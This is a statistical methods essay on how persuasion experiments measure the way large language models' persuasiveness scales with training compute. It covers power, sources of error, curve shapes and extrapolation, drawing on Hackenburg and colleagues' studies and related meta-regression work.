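Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A slope is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true slope is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate falls below that threshold half the time, so power is 50%. For 80% power, the true slope has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

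The table applies this rule to the published slopes. The standard errors for the conversation studies come from Hackenburg and colleagues' Bayesian regressions, and the one for the single-message experiment comes from its confidence interval.

| Models | Estimated slope (pp per tenfold increase) | Standard error (pp) | Smallest slope with 80% power (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, chat-tuned | 1.83 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
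| Conversation, developer post-trained | 0.32 | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Conversation, all models | 1.59 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| Single messages (by parameters) | 2.9 | 0.72 | 2.0 |

Among the developers' models, a true slope of 1.83 pp, the same as for the chat-tuned models, would have had about a 67% chance of reaching significance, and a true slope of 1 pp would have had a 26% chance. The failure to find a reliable slope in this group is therefore weak evidence that the slope is zero. Both percentages are somewhat optimistic, because the scatter is uncertain with so few models.

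### Why the developers' slope is so imprecise

There are 12 estimates for the chat-tuned models and ten for the developers' models, but the standard error is 3.6 times as large for the developers' models. Both parts of the formula contribute to the difference.

Because each conversation study has its own intercept, only differences in size within a study count towards *S*. The published compute figures give an *S* of 12.4 for the chat-tuned models and 4.0 for the developers' models. That difference alone makes the standard error for the developers' models 1.8 times as large. The rest of the gap between the standard errors comes from the scatter, *σ*. Multiplying each standard error by √*S* gives a *σ* of about 0.75 pp for the chat-tuned models and 1.5 pp for the developers' models. Unweighted lines through the published estimates give similar values, 0.85 and 1.4 pp.

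Sampling error accounts for about 0.5 pp of the scatter in each group. Among the chat-tuned models, real differences between models account for about 0.55 pp, so unlimited participants would have reduced the slope's standard error from 0.21 to about 0.16 pp. Nearly all the scatter among the developers' models comes from real differences, so unlimited participants would have reduced the standard error only from 0.76 to about 0.7 pp.

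Fitting a separate unweighted line to each study's developer models shows the instability. The slope is 0.1 pp per tenfold increase in compute in the first study, 1.4 pp in the second and −0.7 pp in the third. Each line is fitted to three or four models.

The separate intercepts also reduce precision. If all the developers' estimates shared one intercept, *S* would be 7.3 instead of 4.0, and the unweighted slope would be 0.8 pp with a standard error of about 0.5 pp, still not significant. A shared intercept would be risky because the studies used different issues and participants. But the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had almost the same persuasive effect in all three studies, which suggests that the differences between them were small. A regression that allowed for small differences but treated large ones as unlikely could recover some of the lost precision.

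Detecting a slope of 1.59 pp among developers' models with 80% power would take about 18 estimates with the same scatter and average spread as the existing ten. Detecting a slope of 1 pp would take about 46. Few developers publish enough about their models' sizes to make that possible, so adding models outside the current range of sizes is more realistic than adding more within it.

### Testing the difference between the groups

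One slope can be significant and another not even when the two are equal, so the difference has to be tested separately. Hackenburg and colleagues did this and estimated that the developers' slope is 1.39 pp lower, with a standard error of 0.66 pp.

This test narrowly rules out equal slopes, which the interval for the developers' slope alone can't do, but it doesn't show that the developers' slope is zero. The joint regression estimates the chat-tuned slope at 1.73 pp, and subtracting the two ends of the interval for the difference from that gives a range of about −1.0 to 1.6 pp for the developers' slope.

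Whether the difference between the slopes is significant may also depend on how the regression treats scatter. In the joint regression, the standard error of the chat-tuned slope rises from 0.21 to 0.30 pp, as it would if both groups had to share a single value of *σ*, which would be too large for the chat-tuned models and too small for the developers'. The separate regressions give a difference of 1.51 pp. If the two slopes are independent, its standard error is about 0.79 pp, and the 95% interval just reaches zero.

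The difference may also be exaggerated, because a test with low power reaches significance mainly when chance inflates the estimate. If the true difference were 1 pp and the standard error 0.66 pp, significant estimates would average about 1.7 pp.

### A slope that varies between issues

Larger models may have a bigger advantage on some issues than on others. In the single-message experiment, the slope across the ten proposals averaged 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard deviation of 2.0 pp (0.87 pp per unit of the natural logarithm of parameters). If slopes are normally distributed across issues, larger models would be less persuasive than smaller ones on about 7% of issues.

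With ten issues, this variation alone gives the average slope a standard error of 0.87/√10, or 0.28 per natural-log unit. The total standard error is 0.31, so the other sources of error add little. Unlimited readers, messages and models would have reduced the standard error only from 0.72 to 0.63 pp per tenfold increase in parameters. Using 40 issues instead of ten would have reduced it to about 0.46 pp, even if the other errors had stayed the same.

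The standard deviation of 0.87 is uncertain too, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.56, so the issues could contribute as little as 0.16 or as much as 0.49 to the standard error. The formula also treats the ten proposals as a random sample of issues, but Hackenburg and colleagues chose proposals on which people were persuadable and average views were moderate. The standard error therefore applies at best to issues of that kind.

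In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that messages about affirmative action had a small average effect that rose little with model size, while messages about veterans' healthcare had a much larger effect that rose more steeply. They point out that size may matter more on some issues, or it may raise persuasiveness by the same proportion on all of them. In the second case, doubling a model's size might add 1 percentage point on an issue where messages are very persuasive and 0.5 percentage points where they are half as persuasive.

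The published estimates allow a rough check of the second interpretation, that the gain is proportional to an issue's average effect. If this were always true, the slopes would have a standard deviation of about 0.51 (1.26 × 2.32/5.77) and correlate perfectly with the average effects. The estimated standard deviation is 0.87 and the estimated correlation is 0.35 (−0.43 to 0.86), so proportional gains probably explain only part of the variation in slopes.

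### The ten issues behind the conversation slope

The slope of 1.83 pp mostly describes ten issues, chosen from YouGov polls, although the conversation studies covered 707 in total. Conversations about those ten issues supply ten of the 12 chat-tuned estimates, and these ten estimates provide nearly nine-tenths of the squared spread. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the range of issues as a reason to expect their results to generalise, but that reason applies less to this slope.

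The published interval does not include the uncertainty from testing only ten issues, because Hackenburg and colleagues' regression uses each model's average effect over all issues and has no term that lets the slope vary by issue. This uncertainty doesn't show up in the scatter around the line either. If larger models have an unusually big advantage on these ten issues, the fitted line will be steeper, but the points can still lie close to it.

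The interval of 1.42 to 2.25 pp therefore describes the uncertainty in the slope for roughly this set of issues, and it would be wider for a broader population of issues. In the single-message experiment, the standard deviation of the slope across issues was 69% of the average slope. If the same proportion held for conversations, the standard deviation would be about 1.26 pp per tenfold increase in compute. The standard error would then be about 0.4 pp instead of 0.21 pp, and the interval would run from about 1.0 to 2.6 pp, still clearly above zero. Borrowing the proportion from another format is a guess, but it is probably better than assuming the slope doesn't vary between issues.

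Hackenburg and colleagues tested the chat-tuned 8B and 405B versions of Llama in both of the first two studies, so the slope between these models can be compared directly. It is 2.0 pp per tenfold increase in compute on the ten issues of the first study and 1.3 pp on the 697 issues of the second, or 1.0 pp with the slightly different estimates from the post-training comparison. The gap between 2.0 and 1.3 has a standard error of about 0.4 pp, so it could be due to chance. It is also about as large as one would expect if the slope varied that much between issues.

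Researchers could fit a separate line for each of the ten issues in the first study without recruiting more participants. Sampling error would give each slope a standard error of about 0.5 pp, small enough to detect variation of 1.26 pp between issues if it exists.

### Models from the same family

The standard error formula assumes that models deviate from the line independently of one another. Models in one family share much of their architecture and training text, so if one is unusually persuasive for its size, the rest may be too.

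The effect on the slope depends on which sizes each family covers. If every family covers the full range, a family's shared advantage raises all its points equally and largely cancels out. If one family supplies the small models and another the large ones, the slope includes the difference between the families. Giving each family its own intercept prevents this, but then only size differences within families help estimate the slope. In the first conversation study, the Qwen models are smaller on average than the Llama models, and about half the squared spread in size is between the two families. With family intercepts, *S* for all the chat-tuned estimates would fall from 12.4 to 6.9, and the standard error would rise from 0.21 to about 0.28 pp if the scatter stayed the same.

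Family intercepts do not solve the problem if the slope differs between families. Developers choose how to change the training text, depth and other details as they make a model larger, and some may do this better than others. The number of families then limits precision in the same way as the number of issues. Chance could easily explain the difference between the slopes of 2.7 pp for Qwen and 2.1 pp for Llama, but two families provide almost no information about how much the slope would vary across others. Adding a dozen more Qwen models would give a very precise slope for Qwen but would barely improve the estimate of that variation.

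Repeated tests of one model are also not independent. The 12 chat-tuned estimates come from ten models, and the ten developer estimates come from seven. Testing GPT-4o again reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove whatever makes GPT-4o more or less persuasive than other models of its size. Three of the ten developer estimates come from its August 2024 version, so those three provide little information about how much models of that size differ. Treating them as three separate models overstates the sample size.

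Standard methods for dependent estimates include adding a shared term for each model or family and calculating standard errors that allow for correlation within groups. *Meta-regression with categorical moderators and dependent effect sizes* notes that in earlier simulations, all the methods compared kept false positives at an acceptable rate when the number of studies was large. Here the independent groups are model families, and two families are far too few for that result to apply.

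### Guidance from other meta-regressions

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a feature of clinical trials, such as their quality, explains differences in the results. Hempel, Miles and colleagues (2013), in *Risk of bias*, simulated 1.5 million meta-analyses to find out when such a test has enough statistical power. Each trial in their simulations corresponds to a model in a scaling curve.

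In one of Hempel and colleagues' scenarios, the trial feature changed the treatment effect by 0.2 standard deviations, and the trials also differed for other reasons. Fifty trials of 50 people gave a power of about 45%. Making each trial ten times larger raised the power only to about 55%, whereas doubling the number of trials of the original size raised it to about 75%. When the trials had no other real differences, only the total number of participants mattered. The developers' models resemble the first case because the real differences between them are large. Power was also lower when only a quarter of the trials had the feature instead of half, which corresponds to a smaller squared spread. Hempel and colleagues conclude that a null result is evidence of no effect only if a power calculation shows that the analysis could have detected one.

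The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to medical reviews, has a simpler rule. *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (2026) reports that the handbook recommends at least ten studies for each explanatory variable but warns that this may be too few if they are unevenly distributed. The reviews that paper examined had a median of 12 studies and investigated a median of four variables. If every estimate counts as a study, both groups in the conversation studies meet the rule for model size, yet one can detect a slope of 0.6 pp and the other only a slope of 2.1 pp. Counting data points is therefore a poor substitute for calculating the standard error.

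Combining published persuasion studies does not yet provide enough data either. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 effect sizes. No single factor, including the model used, significantly predicted the results, which they note may be because there were so few studies. Several factors together explained 82% of the variation between studies. That figure is hard to interpret with only 12 effects, because in an ordinary regression of that size, five predictors unrelated to the results would explain 45% of the variation on average.

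### How to spend a fixed budget

The separate sources of error can be combined in one approximate formula:

standard error² = (*d*² + *s*²/*n*)/*S* + *v*²/*J* + *w*²/*F*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of opinions after adjusting for earlier opinions, and *n* is the number of people per model. The slope varies across *J* issues with a standard deviation of *v*, and across *F* families with a standard deviation of *w*. The formula assumes that every model argues about every issue and that each family contributes equally.

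The first row of the table is a design similar to the first conversation study, with ten chat-tuned models from two families, ten issues, a squared spread of 11 and 1,000 people per model. The assumed values of *d* (0.55), *s* (16) and *v* (1.26 pp) are in line with the estimates above. No one has measured *w*, so its value of 0.5 pp is a guess. Each later row changes the first design as described.

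| Design | Standard error (pp) | Smallest slope with 80% power (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models, ten issues, two families, 10,000 people | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| 20,000 people | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| 20 models, with 500 people each | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Twice the range of sizes on the logarithmic axis | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| Four families | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| 100 issues | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| 100 issues and four families | 0.36 | 1.0 |

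Doubling the number of participants is the most expensive change and makes almost no difference to the chance of detecting a slope. Under these assumptions, sampling error is as large as the real differences between models at about 850 people per model, and the benefit of adding more people shrinks quickly beyond that. Extra participants help more in designs like the single-message experiment, where the smallest models had only about 350 readers each and no one gave an opinion before reading.

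Adding issues to a conversation study takes little extra work because the model writes its arguments during the conversation. With 100 issues and 1,000 people per model, ten people would discuss each issue with each model. That is too few to estimate a model's effect on any one issue, but estimating the average slope doesn't require that. Hackenburg and colleagues already had a list of 697 issues, so testing their full range of chat-tuned models on it would have removed most of this uncertainty with little extra work.

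Adding families is harder, because few developers release several sizes of the same model with open parameters. The new families should cover similar ranges of size, so that family intercepts don't discard much of the spread in size. Four families with three widely spaced sizes each would usually be more informative than one family with 12 sizes.

Widening the range also has practical limits, because very small models may fail to write a coherent argument and very large ones are expensive to train and run. In the table, widening the range helps less than adding issues because it reduces only the first term of the formula. That term is much larger for commercial models, where the real scatter is about 1.5 pp and the range is narrow. Doubling their range would halve the standard error from that term, from 0.76 to 0.38 pp, and lower the smallest detectable slope from 2.1 to about 1.1 pp.

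## Whether the curve bends or levels off

The curve may not be straight even if its slope is estimated precisely. Several other shapes fit the measured effects almost as well as a line does but predict very different effects for larger models.

### Shapes on a logarithmic axis

On a straight line, every tenfold increase in model size adds the same number of percentage points to persuasiveness. On a curve with a plateau, persuasiveness rises steadily and then levels off. With a threshold followed by a plateau, models below a certain size persuade nobody and models above it are all about equally persuasive. An S-curve is a smoother version of this threshold pattern, in which the gain per tenfold increase grows up to an inflection point and shrinks afterwards.

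The table shows hypothetical persuasive effects for each shape. The S-curve is 10 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × (*x* − 24))), where *x* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Straight line (pp) | Plateau (pp) | Threshold, then plateau (pp) | S-curve (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10²³ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 10²⁴ | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 10²⁵ | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8.2 |
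| 10²⁶ | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10²⁷ | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9.9 |
| 10²⁸ | 13 | 8 | 8 | 10.0 |

At the sizes shown up to 10²⁷ FLOPs, the line and the S-curve differ by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is less than the scatter among developers' models in the conversation studies (about 1.5 percentage points). At 10²⁸ FLOPs, they differ by 3 percentage points.

All four shapes flatten when model size is plotted on a linear axis, even the one that is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so flattening on a linear axis is not evidence of a ceiling. A real bend is a change in how much persuasiveness each tenfold increase in model size adds.

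### Squared and cubed terms

The simplest test for a bend adds a squared term to the regression:

persuasive effect = *a* + *b* × *x* + *q* × *x*²

If *q* is negative, the slope falls by 2 × |*q*| with each tenfold increase in size. A cubed term lets the curve bend one way at small sizes and the other way at large ones, as an S-curve does. In the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that neither term significantly improved the fit over a straight line.

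The test of the squared term could reliably detect only a sharp bend. With the 24 model sizes and the scatter estimated earlier, *q* has a standard error of roughly 0.32 pp, so *q* would have to be about 0.9 pp for the test to have 80% power. A curve with that much bend and the same average slope would rise by 6.4 pp per tenfold increase in size at the smallest model and not at all at the largest. If the slope at the largest models had fallen to half its average, the test would have detected the bend only about one time in four. These figures overstate the test's power because they ignore differences in the bend between issues.

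The squared term can also miss an S-curve. If the inflection point is near the middle of the data, the upward bend on one side cancels the downward bend on the other, and only the cubed term can detect the curve.

### Five formulas for single messages

Hackenburg and colleagues ran an exploratory comparison of five formulas, fitting each to individual readers' opinions rather than to the estimated persuasive effects. The AIC and BIC measure how well a formula fits and penalize it for each fitted quantity, with a larger penalty in the BIC. The researchers also refitted each formula with one language model left out at a time and measured its average error in predicting the missing model. Lower values are better in every column.

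| Formula | Shape on a logarithmic axis | AIC above the lowest | BIC above the lowest | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Levels off | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | Levels off | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic | Straight | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | Bends slightly upwards | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Levels off | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

The log-logistic formula, an S-curve in the logarithm of size, has the lowest AIC and BIC. Its AIC is 9.4 lower than the straight line's, which is a substantial difference by some rules of thumb. But its BIC is only 1.5 lower, and the two formulas' prediction errors are almost the same.

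The AIC difference also overstates the evidence because the calculation treats all 19,500 readers as independent. Readers assigned to the same model are all affected by whatever makes that model and its 30 messages unusually persuasive or unpersuasive. By the earlier estimates, for the smallest models this makes the variance of a model's average about 1.5 times as large as the calculation assumes, and for the commercial models more than four times as large. Dividing the improvement in fit by these factors would leave an AIC difference between 0.5 and 6.

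A saturating growth curve fits the data badly, but that is weak evidence against levelling off. The usual form of this curve starts at zero when model size is zero. Here zero would mean complete disagreement with the policy, and even people who read no message were far from that.

Any sign of levelling off depends heavily on GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the only two models above 72 billion parameters. Their sizes are guesses, and they are also the only models with commercial post-training. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 1.7 trillion parameters for both instead of 300 billion, the two S-shaped formulas did better by 15 to 25 AIC points. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it also shows how much the apparent bend depends on the assumed size, because moving two points to the right without raising them flattens any curve drawn through them. Safety training that made these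 two models slightly less persuasive would also flatten the curve.

### Leave-one-out comparison in the conversation studies

For the conversation studies, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the straight line with a generalized additive model (GAM), a flexible curve that can bend wherever the data call for it but pays a penalty for bending. They decided in advance to make this comparison on the pooled data, and later repeated it for the chat-tuned and developer post-trained models separately. The method works as follows:

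1. Leave out one of the 22 estimated effects and fit the straight line to the other 21.
2. Use the fit to calculate a probability distribution for the missing effect, and take the logarithm of the density at its measured value. A confident, accurate prediction scores high, and a confident, wrong one scores very low.
3. Repeat for every estimate and add up the scores. The total estimates the line's expected log predictive density (ELPD), a measure of how well it would predict new data of the same kind.
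4. Do the same for the GAM and subtract the line's score from the GAM's score for each estimate.
5. Compare the sum of these differences with its standard error, √(*n* × variance of the differences), where *n* is the number of estimates.

The researchers kept the line in all three analyses because the GAM did not predict significantly better. The line was the default under this rule, so keeping it doesn't show that it predicts better than the GAM.

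Suppose the true curve levels off, but only the three largest models show it. The line overestimates each of them by 1 pp and the GAM by only 0.4 pp. If both predictions have a standard deviation of 1 pp, the GAM gains (1² − 0.4²)/2, or 0.42, in log predictive density on each. If it loses 0.05 on each of the other 19 estimates because of its flexibility, its total lead is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.8. The researchers would therefore keep the line, even though the GAM cut the error on those three models by more than half.

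The standard error itself is unreliable in such small samples. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, using proofs and simulations of 16 to 1,024 observations. They found that it can be misleading when the two models predict almost equally well, when outliers distort the fit, or when there are fewer than about 100 observations. The third condition applies to the conversation studies, which have 22 estimates in the pooled analysis, 12 for the chat-tuned models and ten for the developers' models. The first may apply too, because the line and the GAM probably make similar predictions over most of the range.

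In the simulations, the usual standard error was mostly too small when samples were small or the models were similar. The errors in the estimated difference could also be strongly skewed, which made the usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors inaccurate. For one pair of nearly equivalent models, Sivula and colleagues proved that this skew persists no matter how much data there is. They also found that when two models predict about equally well, the estimated difference tends to be largest in the samples where the true difference is smallest. The same problems appeared in a simulation that added a flexible spline, a close relative of a GAM, to a simple linear model, with 32 observations and no real spline effect.

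Repeated estimates for the same model weaken the test further. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o appears three times, so leaving out one of its estimates still leaves two at the same point on the axis. Predicting the missing one then mostly tests whether the studies agree, not the shape of the curve. Leaving out all of a model's estimates at once, as in the single-message analysis, would be a stricter test.

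Sivula and colleagues point out that choosing the wrong one of two similar statistical models reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. This is reassuring for predictions about language models within the range of sizes already tested, but a line and a plateau that agree within that range can differ by several percentage points beyond it.

### Arguments for and against a ceiling

Larger models may be more persuasive only because they complete the task more reliably. If so, the persuasiveness of single messages would have a ceiling, because the largest models already have full marks for task completion and would gain nothing from being larger. Hackenburg and colleagues put this ceiling at about 12 percentage points on average across issues, but note that models trained to persuade might exceed it.

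The argument is weakest in assuming that size helps only by improving task completion. The task completion score can't rule out other benefits, because a dull message and a brilliant one can both get full marks. The argument gives a good reason to expect a steep rise among very small models, but a much weaker reason to expect a plateau among large ones.

In the conversation project, Hackenburg and colleagues later measured the effect of single 200-word messages. Messages from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 pp in the first study, and messages from GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9 pp in the third. GPT-4.5 had an estimated 5.5 times the compute, so the gain is equivalent to about 1.1 pp per tenfold increase in compute. But the studies used different issues, and two models are too few to distinguish a slow rise from a plateau.

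The conversation results are better evidence against a low ceiling. Among chat-tuned models, the effect rose from 5.4 pp for Qwen1.5-7B to 8.0 pp for Llama 3.1 70B and 8.7 pp for Llama 3.1 405B, even though basic incoherence should no longer have been a problem at these sizes. The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 pp, so participants' resistance did not limit the effect to 9 or 10 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues mention communication theories that predict hard limits on persuasion, but the conversations don't show where such a limit would be.

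A straight line with a positive slope rises everywhere, so the fitted line is not evidence that persuasiveness keeps rising. Above 10²⁶ FLOPs, the conversation studies tested only GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and both are below the line in the third study. Their results fit a plateau at that scale, but they also fit a continuing rise if the two models' post-training happened to be less effective at making them persuasive.

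### How many models it takes to detect a plateau

Suppose persuasiveness has risen by 1.6 pp per tenfold increase up to some size. One tenfold step further on, a continuing line predicts another 1.6 pp and a plateau predicts no gain. A researcher could compare the average effect of models in two adjacent decades of compute, where a decade is a tenfold range. The number of models needed in each decade for 80% power is

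*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *σ* / *δ*)²

where *σ* is the scatter between models of the same size and *δ* is the difference between the two predictions. With a *σ* of 1.5 pp and a *δ* of 1.6 pp, *n* is 14, for a total of 28 models. The table also shows a slope that halves instead of falling to zero, and the smaller scatter found among chat-tuned models.

| Change in slope | Difference to detect (pp) | Models per decade, developers' post-training (*σ* = 1.5) | Models per decade, chat-tuned (*σ* = 0.75) |
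|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | 1.6 | 14 | 4 |
| Halves | 0.8 | 56 | 14 |

More participants would hardly help, because most of the scatter among the developers' models comes from real differences between them. Even with unlimited participants, the first case would take 13 models per tenfold increase in model size. With two models per tenfold increase, the chance of detecting a complete plateau is about 19%.

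Identical post-training reduces the number of models needed far more, from 14 to four. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when it is this small, because the scatter is then uncertain. It also assumes that the models in the two decades of compute are on average exactly a factor of ten apart, and errors in the estimated compute of closed models could blur that gap.

### Extrapolating to 10 and 100 times the compute

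Hackenburg and colleagues used their pooled line to predict that a model trained with 10 times the compute of the leading models of spring 2025 would be 1.59 pp more persuasive, and one trained with 100 times the compute 3.19 pp more. They compared these gains with the leading models' effect of 10.6 pp. The predicted gains are one and two times the line's slope, so a different slope would change them.

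| Assumption | Gain from 10 times the compute (pp) | Gain from 100 times the compute (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled slope continues | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.3) |
| Chat-tuned slope continues | 1.8 (1.4 to 2.3) | 3.7 (2.8 to 4.5) |
| Developers' slope continues | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.9) | 0.6 (−2.4 to 3.7) |
| Plateau at the largest models tested | 0 | 0 |

Each interval covers uncertainty about the slope but assumes the line stays straight. Because the line could bend, the true uncertainty is larger, especially for 100 times the compute.

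The pooled forecast also assumes that post-training will keep changing with size as it did in this sample. The smallest models in the pooled line are all chat-tuned and the largest all have their developers' post-training, so the slope includes any advantage of developer post-training over chat-tuning, or the reverse. Even if the line is exactly right, a scatter of 1.5 pp means that a single new model could be 3 pp above or below it.

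For single messages, the choice of formula matters even more. Hackenburg and colleagues extended their best-fitting S-curve from 300 billion to 3 trillion and 30 trillion parameters and predicted gains of less than 1 pp and 1.25 pp. The power law implied a gain of perhaps as much as 5 pp. The forecasts differ fourfold even though the two formulas fit the tested models about equally well, with prediction errors of 1.40 for the S-curve and 1.51 for the power law. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between 1 and 5 pp could matter in an election.

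A newer model can be used to test these forecasts only if it was trained with much more compute. For conversations, the first test would require a model trained with about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, ten times the estimate for Grok-3.

### Reporting local slopes

Researchers can report how the slope changes along the axis, and how uncertain each value is, instead of choosing between a line and a curve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) does this for a different outcome, the training compute needed to correct unwanted behaviour such as giving false answers or choosing risky answers to questions about seeking power and wealth. Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against the logarithm of model size. The slopes are therefore exponents, not percentage points, but the problem of detecting a bend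 with seven model sizes is the same.

| Behaviour | Slope, all sizes | Slope, 7 billion and up | Local slope at 72 billion | *p* for squared term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.19) | 1.15 (0.04 to 2.34) | 0.02 |
| Risky answers | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.94) | 0.99 (0.63 to 1.33) | 0.003 |

The local slope is the slope of the fitted quadratic curve at one size, *b* + 2 × *q* × *x*. For both behaviours, the local slope at 72 billion parameters is much higher than the average slope, so a forecast from the straight line could be far too low. The interval for false answers includes slopes close to zero, which a *p*-value alone would not show. Canale preregistered the test of the squared term but labels the local slopes and the refits without small models as exploratory. After correction for the study's five analyses, only the bend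 for risky answers remained significant.

One noisy result at the largest model size can look like a bend in the curve, as happened with a third behaviour, agreeing with the user's stated opinion. Canale's only training run at 72 billion parameters needed far more examples than the runs at 32 billion, and the slope between those two sizes jumped to 4.1. Two more runs at 72 billion needed about as few examples as the smaller models. Including them lowered the slope across models with at least 7 billion parameters from 1.22 to 0.93 and raised the *p*-value of the squared term from 0.33 to 0.83.

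In a separate analysis of eight Pythia models, Canale fitted the line without the largest model and found that the model's result fell within the predicted range. This tests extrapolation more directly than leaving out models from the middle of the size range. Persuasion researchers could do the same by fitting the curve without GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although two models with different post-training would be a weak test.

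Three published estimates give rough local slopes for chat-tuned models in conversation. From Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-7B, the effect rises by 3.1 pp per tenfold increase in compute, and from there to Llama 3.1 405B by 1.4 pp. The difference of 1.7 pp has a standard error of about 1.1 pp, so it could be chance. The switch from Qwen to Llama models may also explain part of it. If the bend is real, the chat-tuned slope of 1.83 pp overstates the gains for larger models, but even the lower slope is far from flat.
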